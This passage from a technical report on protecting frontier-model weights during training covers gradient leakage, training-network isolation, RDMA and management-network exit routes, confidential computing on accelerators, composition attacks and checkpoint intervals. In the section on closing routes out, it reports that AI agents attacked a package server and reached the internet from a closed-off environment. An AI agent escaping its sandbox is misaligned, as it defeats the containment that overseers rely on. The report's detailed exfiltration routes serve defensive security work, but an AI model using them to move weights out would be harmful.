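The calculation also works in reverse. *Differential Privacy* (2025), a paper on attacks that exploit gradients, explains that someone who knows the old weights and the learning rate can estimate the gradient from the new weights. Updates and new weights are therefore nearly interchangeable for an attacker with an old copy of the weights, and the developer should protect both equally.

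Recording gradients is an inefficient way to steal a model, however. In the 16-bit format that *DeepSeek-V4* describes for synchronizing expert gradients, one step of the example run produces 2 TB of summed gradients, as much data as the weights. With ten-second steps, that is about 17,000 TB a day. The attacker would have to apply the updates as they arrived, on hardware near the tap, or copy out far more data than the model contains. Recording gradients makes sense mainly where they pass through places that the weights don't, such as a cable between two sites.

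Training software tends to keep the master weights in the optimizer state, beside the averages $m$ and $v$. NVIDIA counts the master weights and averages as one item in its memory budget and moves them to host memory together. A storage rule that protected "weights" strictly and "optimizer files" loosely could therefore leave the best copy of the model loosely protected.

Gradients can also expose training data. *TIGER* (2026), a paper on reconstructing text from gradients, reviews attacks on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. In one common attack, someone who knows the model invents an input, computes its gradient, and adjusts the input until its gradient matches a participant's. A frontier run should be a much harder target because its summed gradient combines a huge amount of text; SK Telecom used batches of 64 million tokens.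 The gradients that each accelerator computes before the summing cover far less text, so they are the more likely source of a leak.

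## Isolating the training network

An outbound cap protects the weights only if it covers every connection that leaves the enclave. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warns that weights could leave through a data centre's main networks, the separate networks that administrators use to manage machines, or covert channels, which are signals that nobody intended for communication.

### Four networks on every machine

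NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a guide for cloud companies, describes racks of 18 hosts with four accelerators each. Every host connects to four networks.

The scale-up network, NVLink, joins the 72 accelerators inside one rack. It carries the traffic most sensitive to delay, such as the activations that accelerators exchange when they split a matrix between them. The scale-out network joins the racks over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a type of network built for supercomputers. It carries gradients and, in many layouts, weights. Engineers call these two networks the back end.

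The front-end network connects the hosts to storage, to the job scheduler, and usually to the outside. *Resilience for AI Workloads at Scale* (Ekmekcioglu, 2025), a talk, lists its uses in training as loading data, logging and checkpointing. The management network connects to each server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a processor that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely, even when its operating system has crashed.

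| Network | What it connects | What it normally carries | Speed of one host's ports | Time to send 2 TB at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | 72 accelerators in a rack | Activations, gradients, sometimes weights | Fastest of the four | Ends at the rack |
| Scale-out | All racks | Gradients, often weights | 3,200 Gbit/s | 5 seconds |
| Front-end | Hosts, storage, schedulers, outside services | Training data, logs, checkpoints | 400 Gbit/s | 40 seconds |
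| Management | Controllers in servers, switches and power equipment | Commands, sensor readings | 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours |

The speeds are for NVIDIA's GB300 racks, and the times assume that someone has already gathered the whole trillion-weight model on one host. An attacker who controlled many hosts could skip that step. With four accelerators per host, a complete copy of the model occupies 64 hosts, each holding about 31 GB of weights. Each host could send its part through even the slow management port in about four minutes, if the network behind the ports could carry all 64 transfers at once.

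The back-end network moves the most weights, but its cables normally run only between machines in the cluster. Weights are more likely to leave through the other two networks. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a reference design for clusters of its Rubin accelerators, connects both to the customer's wider network. The front end uses its connection to reach code repositories, software registries and data sources.

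### Remote direct memory access

Ordinary network traffic passes through the kernel, the core of the operating system. When a program sends data, the kernel copies it, cuts it into packets, applies the firewall's rules and hands the packets to the network card. The kernel on the receiving machine does the same in reverse. This takes processor time, and accelerators can't start the next step until the slowest transfer finishes.

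Remote direct memory access (RDMA) involves the kernel only during setup. A program registers a region of memory with its network card, which issues a key for that region. The program gives the key to its partner on another machine, and the partner can then have its own card read or write the region at any time. The partner puts each request in a queue that its card reads directly, and the two cards move the data between the machines' memories. The region can be in an accelerator's memory, in which case the data need not pass through host memory.

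The cards check the key on each request, so RDMA does have access control. But host firewalls and most monitoring programs only monitor what passes through the kernel, so they can detect a program setting up an RDMA connection but not the data that then moves over it. Ekmekcioglu says that poor visibility into the queues also slows engineers when they diagnose faults.

Inspecting the traffic inside the network instead would be difficult. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank study of existing standards, concludes that accelerator networks lack the necessary inspection points and that monitoring methods from office networks may not work at these networks' speeds. The example layout supports the concern about speed, since updated weights alone account for about 126 TB of traffic per step, or 100 Tbit/s with ten-second steps. Inspection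 equipment that fails can also stop the run. According to Ekmekcioglu, when a link drops for more than a few seconds, the accelerators' communication times out, the job fails, and it has to go back to its last checkpoint.

It makes more sense to give the back-end network no connection to outside networks than to inspect its traffic. The front-end network is harder to protect because it does connect to the outside, and NVIDIA's design also uses RDMA there for fast storage, so a host firewall can't see the largest transfers.

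Newer machines can enforce rules on the network card itself. NVIDIA's BlueField cards are small computers with their own processors and operating system, and they can keep storage traffic apart from other traffic without relying on the host. But Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) explain in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that in the cards' default mode the host's administrator can reach and reconfigure them. At SL4, the developer can't trust the host, so it would need the cards' stricter mode, which blocks this access. Reinstalling the host's software leaves the card's software untouched, so the developer has to reinstall both.

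### Closing the routes out

Keeping the back-end switches unconnected to anything outside is easy, since training doesn't need such a connection. But every host is on both the back end and the front end, so a program can receive weights over the back end and send them out over the front end. Isolating the back end therefore does little unless the front end also stops at the enclave's boundary. This is another reason to put the storage inside the enclave.

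Within the cluster, the developer can separate jobs. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* describes how InfiniBand does this with partitions. A central program, the subnet manager, assigns each host to partitions, and hosts that share none can't exchange traffic even if cables connect them. A researcher's small experiment then can't reach the main run's machines. Partitions don't protect a run from its own machines, though, because all the accelerators that hold a copy of the model have to be in the same partition. Whoever controls the subnet manager can also change the partitions.

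Data and code still have to enter the training network. The strictest method is a one-way link, often called a data diode, with a transmitter on the outside and only a receiver on the inside. Ordinary file transfers don't work over this link because they require the receiver to confirm what has arrived. Over a two-way link, with standard 1,500-byte packets and a 40-byte confirmation for every two, importing 10 TB of text sends about 130 GB back out, more than a 25 kbit/s outbound link can carry in a year. Most of that would be fixed header data, but software on a compromised machine could hide other data in the confirmations. On a one-way link, the sender adds enough redundant data for the receiver to repair losses, and a person requests a new copy if that fails.

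The import service can also give an attacker a way out of the network. Nanos and colleagues report that in May 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the server that supplied software packages to their closed-off environment and reached the internet through it. The server could connect to both sides, as such servers normally do. With a one-way link, the half that fetches packages would be outside, and the half that hands them out could not send anything back.

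A one-way link does not block harmful content in the data it carries. Thiergart and colleagues recommend holding all outside data in a physically separate staging area until software has screened it for poisoned or malicious material, with people reviewing what the software flags. They acknowledge that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The developer therefore still needs the outbound cap to protect against theft.

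### The management network as an exit

The management network is the easiest of the four to overlook because nobody sends weights over it in normal operation. In NVIDIA's Rubin design, it reaches the controllers of every server, switch, storage system and power supply, and it has its own outside connection so that administrators can get in when the main network is down. A cap on the front end wouldn't cover this connection. One management port runs at 1 Gbit/s, 40,000 times the 25 kbit/s that a strict cap would allow for the entire enclave.

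An attacker who controls a BMC has a good chance of controlling the server as well. Guo and Tomlinson, in their draft for NIST, point out that a BMC can change a machine's firmware and boot behaviour. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers studied BMC firmware that is common across the industry, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine. They also got from the BMC into the host's operating system without a user account there. The supplier has since fixed the flaws, but a server's security still depends heavily on firmware that its owner rarely sees.

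NVIDIA advises putting baseboard management controllers (BMCs) on isolated networks, keeping them off the internet, installing updates promptly and logging the controllers' activity. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends that operators classify the management network as Tier-0, the category for systems whose compromise endangers everything else. Administrators should also use separate accounts and computers for this network, so that a researcher's stolen login doesn't give an attacker access to it.

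Confining weights also requires removing the outside connection or routing it through the same capped exit as all other traffic. NVIDIA describes its management network as physically and logically isolated, but the network shares larger switches with other traffic and is separated from it by the switches' configuration. An attacker who could reconfigure those switches could undo the separation. RAND calls for hardware limits at SL4, which suggests using separate switches and cables throughout and keeping the administrators' consoles inside the enclave.

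### One batch in, one log line out

Suppose the example cluster trains on batches of 64 million tokens, as SK Telecom did. After screening in the staging area, the text crosses the one-way link to storage inside the enclave, where software converts it into four-byte token IDs. Each batch is 256 MB, so with ten-second steps the run reads about 26 MB per second from storage, a tiny fraction of the back-end traffic.

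For each step, the hosts fetch their share of the text over the front-end network, about 4 MB for each of the 64 groups of accelerators, and copy it to the accelerators. After that, NVLink and the scale-out network carry only the activations and gradients computed from the text, along with the loss, which the accelerators average over the cluster.

One host then writes a log line with the step number, the loss, the size of the gradient and the time taken, perhaps 200 bytes in all. The line goes over the front-end network to a log server inside the enclave, and from there to a gateway at the boundary. The gateway accepts only these fields, rounds each to a set number of digits, and passes the line through the capped exit to the engineers' dashboard.

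Sending one line every ten seconds uses 160 bits per second, less than 1% of a 25 kbit/s exit. Even if an attacker replaced every byte of every line with pieces of the weights, sending out a 2 TB model would take more than 3,000 years, and a version compressed to 200 GB would take more than 300. The rounding and the fixed format further limit how much data an attacker could hide, but the low data rate matters more.

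### NIST's draft guidance

Official guidance for such networks is still at an early stage. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, Special Publication 800-239, adapts NIST's earlier advice on supercomputers to AI data centres. NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026 and had not published a final version by early December. The draft covers only the computing environment, not buildings, power, cooling or staff.

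Guo and Tomlinson divide a data centre into four zones. The computing zone contains the accelerators and the back-end networks. The data storage zone contains datasets and saved files. Users, outside data and requests to models come in through the access zone, and administrators configure and monitor everything from the management zone, which the BMCs connect to. They also describe data transfer nodes, which move data between outside storage and the fast storage inside. In describing these nodes, they remark that some high-security sites can limit the rate of their gateways in both directions. This supports the idea of an outbound cap, but they give no figure and don't say whether software or hardware should enforce the limit.

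The draft groups threats under fourteen headings. The most relevant to weights are insiders, tampered hardware and software, tenants who share machines, firmware that works below the operating system, accelerator memory that keeps traces of earlier jobs, and connections between sites. Others include prompt attacks, denial of service and chips that silently miscalculate. The draft mentions RDMA only as something training needs for speed. No heading covers the back-end network, which seems a real omission given how little of its traffic anyone can inspect.

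Guo and Tomlinson's recommendations include monitoring communication between machines for unusual patterns, requiring human approval for critical actions, and adopting zero trust, a policy of checking every user, device and request, even inside the network. Their claim that zero trust stops an attacker from stealing the model even after one component is compromised is too optimistic for training. A compromised host is a legitimate member of the run with valid credentials, and under full sharding the other machines routinely send it weights.

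Thiergart and colleagues go further by requiring accelerators to identify themselves to one another before exchanging data, using keys built into the hardware and without relying on the hosts. Accelerators must also be able to prove which firmware they are running. Together with encryption on the links, this would keep a compromised host from posing as an accelerator or reading the traffic.

### What isolation costs

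Isolating the training network hampers monitoring more than anything else. NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Observability* notes that accelerators produce large volumes of measurements, and that engineers have to relate signals from thousands of accelerators to find a fault. If each of 16,384 accelerators reports 100 four-byte readings every ten seconds, they produce about 5.2 Mbit/s, more than 200 times the capacity of a 25 kbit/s exit. An exit with enough capacity for all of this data could leak a 2 TB model in about 35 days, or a 200 GB version in three and a half.

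The readings therefore have to stay inside, which is feasible. NVIDIA's *Observability Stack Configuration* shows how to install a logging system from a software registry within the cluster, and programs inside can then send out only alerts and summaries. But engineers outside would see less than they are used to, including details that can help reveal a slowdown. In an NVIDIA demonstration, engineers deliberately slowed the network during a large training job, and a live dashboard showed each accelerator's computing speed fall from about 310 to 268 trillion operations per second. On the example cluster, a 13% slowdown that went unnoticed for a day would waste the equivalent of a day's work from more than 2,000 accelerators.

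Diagnosis usually takes a person with access. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft, engineers in distant offices can join the SL5 Network over encrypted links, but they can't open a session inside the Weight Enclave. Without an outside connection to the BMCs, restarting a dead machine also takes someone on site. A developer would therefore need skilled staff on site around the clock, which is expensive but costs much less than leaving the accelerators idle.

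Outside vendors lose their remote access too. NVIDIA's *Telemetry Requirements* requires cloud companies to send NVIDIA metrics and logs from their machines, preferably within 120 seconds, including data on the front-end and back-end networks. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes a program that regularly collects measurements from customers' accelerators. Neither arrangement fits an enclave that lets little data out. The developer would have to agree on different terms, send the vendor a reviewed extract when something breaks, or bring the vendor's engineers in. Thiergart and colleagues' rules require a cleared escort for visiting engineers at all times and a log of everything they do. A repair that a vendor could make remotely in an hour might take days.

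Isolating the training network is harder on a rented cluster, because the cloud provider normally runs the management network and the switches. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* includes rules that stop customers' traffic from reaching the management networks, but the provider has to set them up correctly. Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026 and found that several providers hadn't. Some left management networks open to customers. On one cluster, a default InfiniBand partition that should have been removed let the testers list 532 machines and connections, including other customers'. On another, a single key belonging to the provider gave full control of every host.

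These tests are better evidence about smaller cloud companies than about the clusters that leading developers use, and the testers mostly saw information about other customers, not those customers' data. Nanos and colleagues note that leading AI companies generally rent whole machines and give the provider only read access to their systems. Renting whole machines removes the risk from other customers on the same host, but the provider still owns the building, and someone has to run the BMCs and switches. For SL4, the developer would have to take those over as well, and would then be running most of the data centre itself.

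## Protecting weights inside accelerators and on the links between them

A cap on outbound data limits how much an intruder can take out of the enclave, but an intruder inside may still be able to read the weights. A host can normally read its accelerators' memory, so anyone who controls its operating system can read every weight shard stored there. Confidential computing removes that access by using hardware to keep data unreadable to the operating system, administrators and anyone listening on the cables, even while the accelerator is processing it.

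The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many measures at the upper security levels, but they agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing is important. RAND calls for it from SL4, "when available", because the versions for accelerators were not yet ready for production in 2024. RAND also requires that the hardware resist physical attack, that the key that encrypts the weights never leave it, and that it run only audited, signed code that returns only the model's answers. The last condition suits inference, but during training accelerators must also send out gradients, updated weights and checkpoints, and thousands of them need to read what the others send.

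### From a key in the chip to a training step

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with the generation of accelerators that includes the H100, but it has published few details of how it works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100. The accelerator can't provide the protection alone. It needs a confidential virtual machine on the host, a simulated computer whose memory the host's processor encrypts so that the host's own operating system can't read it. Intel and AMD both sell processors with this feature. The training program and the accelerator's driver run inside the virtual machine, and the protection builds up in steps:

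1. **Identity.** During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique key into fuses on the chip. Only one security processor on the chip can read it.
2. **Boot.** When the accelerator starts, another small processor checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware before running it. In a measured boot, the chip also records hashes of what it loaded.
3. **Session keys.** The driver and the accelerator agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for commands and for data.
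4. **Attestation.** The accelerator issues a report on its identity and firmware, signed with a key that traces back to the one in the fuses. The host's processor issues a similar report on the virtual machine.
5. **Key release.** A server run by the developer compares both reports with a list of approved configurations. If they match, it releases the key that decrypts the weights. The same check can guard the keys to checkpoints.
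6. **Transfer in.** The virtual machine encrypts the data again with a session key and places it in ordinary host memory. The accelerator fetches it and decrypts it inside the chip.
7. **Computation.** The accelerator works on readable numbers in its own memory while a hardware firewall keeps the host out.
8. **Transfer out.** The accelerator encrypts its results before they leave the chip.

Attestation shows which software started, but not whether that software is safe. If a malicious package gets into the approved software, as torchtriton might have, the attestation reports will still match the approved list, so the developer still has to review its training software.

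Outsiders also have trouble checking NVIDIA's design because most of the code is secret and the new protections are built on many older components. Data reaches the accelerator by several routes, each with its own format and safeguards, which makes mistakes harder to find. Gu and colleagues could test only one accelerator at a time because their machine didn't support confidential computing across several.

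### What the SL5 draft requires

Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to protect itself from its host. The accelerator must control which parts of its memory the host can reach, and even a host administrator with full privileges must not be able to override that. It must cut off the host's access before decrypting incoming data and restore it only after encrypting its results. It keeps its keys in a dedicated store that the host can't read.

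The same rules require encryption on the links between chips and tamper protection wherever data is readable, including the cores that do the arithmetic. An accelerator that detects tampering might erase its data. Protection has to begin in the factory, because a chip altered during manufacture could bypass the other protections. The rule that code must be signed also covers operators, the small programs that perform tasks such as multiplying two matrices. Before accepting a delivery, the developer should test a sample of the accelerators to confirm that these features work.

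NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, the generation after the H100's, meet only part of this:

| Requirement in the SL5 draft | NVIDIA Blackwell |
|---|---|
| The accelerator itself keeps the host out of its memory | Depends on the confidential virtual machine |
| Accelerators encrypt the traffic between chips | Available on NVLink |
| Tamper protection wherever data is readable | NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks |
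| The accelerator runs only signed code, including every operator | Code checks also depend on the virtual machine |
| Approved operations can't leak data in combination | No mechanism |

The virtual machine has full power to configure the accelerator, so anyone who breaks into it also undermines the accelerator's protection. Gu and colleagues note that researchers have found a series of flaws in both Intel's and AMD's versions, and that fixing them requires timely firmware updates. The virtual machine is also a large target because it contains a complete operating system and all the training software.

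Physical attacks are harder to assess. NVIDIA's threat model includes an attacker who taps the connection between processor and accelerator or removes an accelerator from its slot, but not one who opens the chip's package to probe the wiring or memory inside. Gu and colleagues consider such probing technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. These obstacles are reassuring against most thieves, but less so against a state that can buy hundreds of the same chips to practise on.

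Because the model is sharded, one accelerator in the trillion-weight example holds 7.8 GB, or 0.4% of the model, so the attacker would have to open 256 running accelerators in a guarded building to get a complete copy. An identity key would be more valuable to the attacker, because a counterfeit device with a genuine key could pass attestation and receive weights from real accelerators.

### Readable weights in accelerator memory

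Confidential computing doesn't encrypt the accelerator's own memory. Gu and colleagues explain that code and data must be in plaintext there while the accelerator uses them. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) agree in *CloakLM*, saying that NVIDIA's protection controls who may read the memory but leaves its contents unencrypted because decrypting on every read would be too slow. Someone who got around the access controls, through a firmware flaw or by probing the hardware, would find unencrypted weights. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, instead describe the weights as encrypted in that memory.

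Finding the weights would be fairly easy, since standard software stores them in long, orderly blocks. CloakLM, a program for machines that serve finished models, shuffles the layers and scatters their pieces across memory. The weights are then hard to reassemble from a raw copy of the memory without the map that the serving software keeps. Jain and colleagues say this makes theft harder, but don't claim that it keeps the weights secret.

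It would add little at SL4 or above, where the attacker may control the host, because the program relies on the host's operating system to protect the map. Jain and colleagues also leave training to future work, arguing that weights in training are less exposed because they keep changing and stay on a few tightly managed clusters. The point about clusters is reasonable, but the changes offer little protection because each step alters the weights only slightly. A copy collected over several steps would mix neighbouring versions of the model and probably still work.

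### The newest racks

NVIDIA's latest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing from single hosts to a rack of 72 accelerators and 36 processors. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes it as the company's first system to protect a whole rack, encrypting traffic on every bus and across the NVLink network. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* describes the rack as a single trusted environment. NVIDIA now lists the rack as in full production.

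This is an improvement for training, since 72 accelerators can exchange activations and gradients without exposing them on the rack's cables. It does not settle the two main complaints in the SL5 draft: the accelerators still depend on their hosts, whose processors remain part of the protected system, and encrypting the links does not protect against someone who opens a chip.

A frontier run is also much larger than a rack. One complete copy of the example model takes up 256 accelerators, or four racks. Accelerators that hold the same shard exchange gradients and updated weights at every step, and most of them are in different racks. That traffic uses the scale-out network, which NVLink encryption does not cover.

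### What protection costs during training

Few measurements exist of training with protection switched on, and their results differ greatly. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without confidential computing on one host with eight Blackwell B200 accelerators. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied up to eight accelerators in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that supported several at once, so they emulated the encryption with their own programs.

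| Study | Workload | Accelerators | Time per step with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | 8, real protection | 1.11 times as long |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41 billion weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 8, real protection | 1.13 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41 billion weights, 8-bit arithmetic | 8, real protection | 1.24 times |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, default settings | 4, emulated | 41.6 times |
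| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, gradients sent in larger batches | 4, emulated | 3.03 times |

Lee and colleagues explain why communication can multiply the cost. In a common form of all-reduce, $n$ accelerators form a ring and cut their gradients into $n$ pieces. In each round, every accelerator passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. After $n-1$ rounds each piece has its total somewhere in the ring, and another $n-1$ rounds pass the totals to everyone. With protection on, each accelerator has to encrypt one piece and decrypt another in every round, and each of these operations includes an integrity check. Two operations in each of the $2(n-1)$ rounds make $4(n-1)$ for one all-reduce. If a training step includes $k$ separate all-reduces, the number of cryptographic operations per accelerator is

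$$4k(n-1).$$

GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, uses 142 all-reduces per step at the default settings, for a total of 1,704 operations on four accelerators. ResNet-50, a small image model, uses five, for a total of 60 operations.

The amount of data grows much more slowly than the number of messages, because the pieces shrink as the ring gets longer. Each accelerator sends $2(n-1)/n$ times the size of its gradient, which never exceeds twice that size. Most of the slowdown in the emulation therefore came from a fixed overhead on each message, so batching the gradients into 9 transfers per step instead of 145 cut the slowdown from 41.6 times to about 3.

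The emulated figures are a poor guide to current hardware. Lee and colleagues checked their emulation against real hardware only on a single H100, where no gradients travel between chips. Their GPT-2 XL test also gave each accelerator only one piece of text per step, so there was little computation relative to communication. On real B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid found that encryption lowered the speed of direct transfers over NVLink by 11% to 18%. Small messages slowed more, with delays rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

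The performance loss is much smaller when serving a finished model. For a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 3% on eight accelerators and 1.5% on four. The loss fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens to about 1% for answers of 2,048. The model first reads the whole prompt at once, and the accelerators exchange activations for all its tokens. It then writes one token at a time, which needs little communication, and most of that time is spent waiting for memory. Long answers therefore spread the communication-heavy first phase over more output.

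Training has no such low-overhead phase. Every step processes whole texts at once, as a model does when reading a prompt, then adds a backward pass and an exchange of gradients. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire training slowdown to encrypted communication between accelerators. The arithmetic itself ran as fast as before. They attribute the worse result for 8-bit arithmetic to faster arithmetic making communication a larger share of a shorter step. That doesn't quite fit their figures, since the 8-bit step took longer than the 16-bit one even without protection.

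A slowdown of 11% to 13% is substantial but not prohibitive. It would have added eight to ten days to SK Telecom's planned 75-day run. On the example cluster of 16,384 accelerators, it would be equivalent to losing about 1,600 to 1,900 of them.

Those figures cover only eight accelerators in one host, and communication between hosts may add considerably more overhead. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential computing on Blackwell blocks direct transfers between an accelerator and the network card, so data has to pass through the processors of both hosts, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 GB/s per accelerator. They did not measure the effect on a job that spans several hosts.

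At every step in the example run, each accelerator exchanges about 7.8 GB of gradients with its counterparts and then receives 7.8 GB of new weights. On a network with 100 GB/s per accelerator, this takes about 0.16 seconds. At 10 GB/s it takes 1.6 seconds, or 16% of a ten-second step, unless the software can overlap it with computation. It could take twice as long if incoming and outgoing data share a processor core, since the software currently uses only about one core per accelerator for encryption. Sending activations between racks would add more time.

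A newer standard, TDISP, would let accelerators and network cards join the protected environment directly, which should remove the detour. The system that Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026 did not yet support TDISP. Until support is common, a developer can't be confident that the overhead measured on eight accelerators will hold for thousands.

The slow path also makes it slower to keep master weights and Adam's averages in host memory. This normally adds only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to a step, but at 10 GB/s, moving the 15 to 20 GB would take 1.5 to 2 seconds in each direction. Saving a checkpoint is much less of a problem, because each accelerator in the example has only 0.73 GB of training state to send.

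Confidential computing also makes slow runs harder to diagnose. In this mode, NVIDIA disables detailed timing and profiling of programs on the accelerator because those measurements could leak protected data. Engineers who already work without interactive sessions inside the enclave would lose these measurements too.

### Sequences of approved operations

Even if an accelerator runs only signed operators and encrypts everything that a host could intercept, a compromised host may still control which operators run, in what order, and on what data. Training needs an operation that copies results such as the loss out of the accelerator, and the host could use that same operation to copy out a block of weights. RAND gives a simpler example, a function that returns the single weight at a chosen position, which reveals almost nothing per call but the whole model after enough calls.

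To prevent such composition attacks, the approval has to cover the whole sequence, including what goes into each operation, where the result goes and how often the sequence may run. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to do this.

One approach is to have the accelerator check the sequence itself. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) does this in a prototype built by changing the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. The design needs no confidential virtual machine and treats the entire host as hostile. The accelerator receives the model and data in encrypted form and decrypts them only after removing the host's access to the relevant memory. The host's software still prepares the list of tasks, but the accelerator checks both the tasks and the operator programs before the model starts. This check, called task attestation, lets the accelerator detect an extra copying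 task that a compromised host has added to the list. After the run, the accelerator encrypts the results before giving the host access to that memory again.

Dhar and colleagues measured inference slowdowns of 0.91% for a model with 125 million weights and 0.028% for one with 8 billion. Their design does not defend against attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing. In training, the accelerator would seldom need to check a new sequence of operations, because a run repeats much the same sequence at every step. But each sequence also includes exchanges with other accelerators, so a check on one device is only as good as the checks on the devices it communicates with.

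The other remedy is to allow only fused kernels, which are fixed, verified bundles of operations that the host can only start as a whole. For training, a fused kernel might take in encrypted text, run a complete step and release only the loss. A developer could verify these kernels without waiting for the chip maker to change its firmware, but would have to verify them again whenever researchers changed the model or the training method.

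Large fused programs may also run faster under confidential computing. Each task a host submits takes at least 12 microseconds longer because the command travels over an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, a series of about 180 separate tasks took 2.41 times as long with protection on. Recording the series in advance and submitting it as a single unit reduced this to 1.04 times. Such a recording is not a verified kernel, but the test shows that the safer approach need not be slower.

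Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either remedy is practical for training, or whether accelerators that meet their other requirements will be available in time. They urge developers to negotiate with chip makers while the chips are still being designed, because hardware features take years to develop.

### A device that never outputs weights

The tamper-resistant device that RAND wants at SL5 is a more radical design, modelled on the hardware security modules that banks and website certificate authorities use to store their most important cryptographic keys. These modules use a key on request but never reveal it. The machine learning version would store the weights and only allow running or fine-tuning the model. The hardware would have no function for outputting weights, so a thief couldn't obtain them by stealing a signing key or tricking an administrator.

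Even so, fine-tuning would need tight limits. Users who could choose any loss function could design one that revealed the weights bit by bit. RAND therefore wants the hardware to restrict the available settings so that all the requests a device receives in its lifetime, taken together, would not reveal the model.

Training from scratch is the hard case, because RAND leaves open whether and how such devices should synchronize weights with one another. If they do, the rule that a device never outputs its weights would have to change to allow sending them only to genuine devices of the same type. Devices could enforce this with attestation and encryption, but a single counterfeit or compromised device could then receive weights from all its partners.

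The layout of the run can reduce the problem. Most of the weight traffic in the example comes from the sharded optimizer. Without it, each accelerator would update its own weights and store 47 GB of master weights and averages instead of 0.73 GB. This might be acceptable, since a B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory. The devices would still have to exchange gradients, and someone with an old full checkpoint could use those to work out the new weights. RAND lists extracting weights through gradients as another unsolved problem.

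RAND's fallback is to train outside the modules, on the isolated network, and load only the finished weights into them. Its more recent work also focuses on finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) describes SL5 facilities for running trained models and argues that developers could build them today with proven technology. These facilities require fixed software and very limited connections, which would restrict a service heavily and a training run much more, because engineers keep changing the code during training.

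A module that never outputs weights could not save an ordinary checkpoint. It could save an encrypted checkpoint that only other modules could read, but if those modules failed or lost the key, the developer would lose the training run.

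## Why runs save checkpoints so often, and where they go

In a frontier run, some machine breaks every few hours, and one broken machine can stop all the others. If the training state existed only in the accelerators, the developer would repeatedly lose it. The run therefore copies that state elsewhere many times a day, and every place that receives a copy needs protection.

Training is usually synchronous: all accelerators go through each step together. None can update its weights until the all-reduce has collected gradients from the others, so when one accelerator dies, the rest wait until a timer expires. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, explains that the usual communication software fixes its list of members at the start, so the remaining accelerators can't drop the dead one and carry on. Operators have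 to swap in a spare machine, rebuild the connections across the cluster and load the last checkpoint on every machine. The run then repeats whatever it did after that checkpoint.

The broken machine may also have held the only copy of some data the run needs. In the trillion-weight example, the cluster has 64 working copies of the weights but only one copy of Adam's averages, split into 16,384 pieces. If one piece is lost, the run can't continue exactly as before.

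### How often large runs fail

Small clusters can run for days without trouble. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses 55 days of a run in which the Korean company Upstage trained its Solar Open model on 480 accelerators. The run stopped abnormally every 56 hours on average. Doubling the number of accelerators roughly halves the time between failures, according to *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault tolerance.

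*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's figure for training Llama 3, and *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a projection for a much larger cluster.

| Accelerators | Average time between failures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 56 hours | Measured on the Solar Open run |
| 16,000 | 2.8 hours | Hardware failures, reported by Meta for Llama 3 |
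| 32,000 | About 2.6 hours | Worked out from Meta's 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, with eight accelerators per server |
| 100,000 | 18 minutes | Reported by Meta |
| 131,072 | 14 minutes | Projected |

Meta's run on 32,000 accelerators was about as reliable as its earlier run on half as many, so reliability can improve. The figure for 100,000 is much worse than the roughly 50 minutes that proportional scaling would suggest. Salpekar and colleagues counted 678 interruptions on the 32,000-accelerator run. Hardware caused 78% of them, and the most common cause was the accelerators' own memory.

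Engineers also stop runs on purpose, so they would need checkpoints even if hardware never failed. On ByteDance's platform, 17% of the training incidents over three months were manual restarts to change code or data.

### The best interval between saves

Saving too often wastes time on saves, and saving too rarely wastes time on repeated work. Let $\delta$ be the time a save holds up training, $M$ the average time between failures and $T$ the interval between saves. The share of time lost is roughly

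$$\frac{\delta}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}.$$

Here $\delta/T$ is the cost of saving. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval, so the run repeats $T/2$ of work once every $M$. The sum is smallest when the two costs are equal, which gives the Young–Daly rule:

$$T = \sqrt{2\,\delta M}$$

With a 60-second save and a failure every three hours (10,800 seconds), the best interval between saves is $\sqrt{2 \times 60 \times 10{,}800} \approx 1{,}140$ seconds, or 19 minutes. At that interval, the example run would write its 12 TB of training state about 76 times a day. That averages 10.5 GB/s, more than three million times what a 25 kbit/s cap would allow.

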